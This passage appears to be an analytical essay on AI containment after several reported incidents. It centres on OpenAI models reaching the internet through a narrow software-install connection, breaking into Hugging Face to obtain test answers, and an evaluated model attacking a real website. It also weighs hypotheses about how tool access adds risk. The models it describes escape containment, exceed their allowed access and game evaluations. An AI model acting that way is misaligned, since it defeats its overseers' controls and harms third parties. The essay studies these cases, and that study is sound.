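Without Claude Code, the extortionist could still have asked Claude for advice but would have had to carry it out by hand, which would probably have meant fewer victims. The extortionist might have used another company's model instead, so the benefit of withholding Claude Code would have depended on whether competitors withheld their tools too. The spies were better able to manage without Claude, but they would most likely have attacked fewer organisations, and more slowly.

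In the Australian case, an agent with no web access could not have reached the Medicare portal, but it could not have done its research either. A milder restriction would have been enough on the wikis. If the connection had really only let the agents read pages, they could not have left messages but could still have looked things up.

In another test, simply keeping the model disconnected from the internet would probably have prevented an attack on a real website. Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, was evaluating an OpenAI model in an environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. The model attacked the website, apparently taking it for part of the simulation. OpenAI said that this involved no sophisticated escape, only a wrong setting and a basic weakness in the site.

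At Hugging Face, OpenAI had already withheld internet access except for a narrow connection for installing software. That connection was enough for a break-in, even if this particular one did little damage. This fits Jacob Hilton and Paul Christiano's 2022 argument that more capable models need less access to do harm, and the amount they needed had evidently fallen a long way.

Access still made some difference, though. The models could run code and had some network connection, and they spent a lot of computing power on reaching the internet because the answers were there. Christiano's stronger claim was that a model dangerous with the web would very likely be dangerous without it, but nobody has shown that these models could have stolen from Hugging Face by exchanging text with a person. They seem to have been in the middle range where containment can work, but only if it is tighter than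 what OpenAI had built.

The case therefore does little to separate hypothesis A, that tool access adds little risk at any level of capability, from hypothesis B, that it adds much more once models are strong. Defenders of both expected that a strong model might escape from an imperfectly isolated machine. A defender of A can say that the models escaped anyway, so giving them internet access would have changed little. A defender of B can reply that all the damage happened after they reached the internet, and that a fully disconnected machine would have prevented it. The Medicare, wiki and Irregular cases favour B somewhat more, because ordinary restrictions would probably have worked in each of them.

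OpenAI seems to have reached a similar view about its own research. It told Forlini that it had blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and had extended its monitoring to all of that work. OpenAI had given WebGPT a browser, but it was now boxing its models again, at least those it had not finished training. Its first controls after Hugging Face came "at the cost of research velocity", a sacrifice Hilton had thought too great in 2022.

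### How bad was Hugging Face?

In *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026), on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen listed three ways to revise one's views after the attack. It had come sooner and was more dramatic than he had expected, which was a reason to worry more. But a supposedly inferior Chinese model had done well in defence, and as far as anyone could tell "absolutely no one was harmed", which were both reasons to worry less. He called the net effect indeterminate and complained that few people were paying attention to the reassuring parts.

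Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejected both reassurances. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he said that the Chinese model helped Hugging Face investigate only after the attackers had taken what they came for, and had not defended anything. OpenAI gives the defenders more credit, saying that Hugging Face's staff and agents detected and stopped the activity. But OpenAI also confirmed that its models got the test answers, so the defence came too late to prevent the theft.

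Alexander mainly objected to the idea that a mild first example should reassure anybody. If forecasters warn of a hurricane, light rain from its outermost cloud is no reason to expect a gentle hurricane. He argued that people already know roughly how much damage hacking can do and that AI keeps improving. They had been unsure whether an AI would attack anyone without being told to, and now one had.

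Suppose one person thinks that a tenth of such break-ins would do serious harm and another thinks that none would. The first would give a break-in a 90% chance of being harmless and the second would give it 100%, so a harmless one shifts the odds towards the second by a factor of only 1.1. The fact that the attack happened at all can shift the odds much more. If one person had given it a 50% chance of happening by mid-2026 and another had given it 5%, the attack shifts the odds towards the first by a factor of ten. Cowen was right about the direction of his third update, but the update should usually be small.

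More mild cases would strengthen the evidence that serious harm is rare. If none of OpenAI's 19 published incidents did serious harm, and if they were independent, the share of such incidents that do serious harm is probably below about 15%. A rate near 15% would still be high for something that happened repeatedly within a few months, and the incidents were hardly independent, since many of the agents probably had similar training.

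The agent at Hugging Face avoided destroying things, which is a better argument for Cowen's side than the one he gave. An employee who helped write the company's report said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hurricanes have a known pattern, with the worst near the centre, but nobody had seen a runaway agent of this kind before, so its restraint is evidence about how such agents behave. The restraint may also reflect the task, because deleting Hugging Face's data would not have helped a model that was looking for answers in it.

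Platformer complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to accept what the attack implied. In 2023 a LessWrong commenter had predicted a reaction like this, with moderate harms persuading the public that the danger was small. The actual reaction was stronger than that commenter expected. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had paused training after the attack, but did not say which models were affected, and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on slowing AI development. After the Medicare breach, Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator. These responses are only a few months old, and the Australian regulator does not exist yet.
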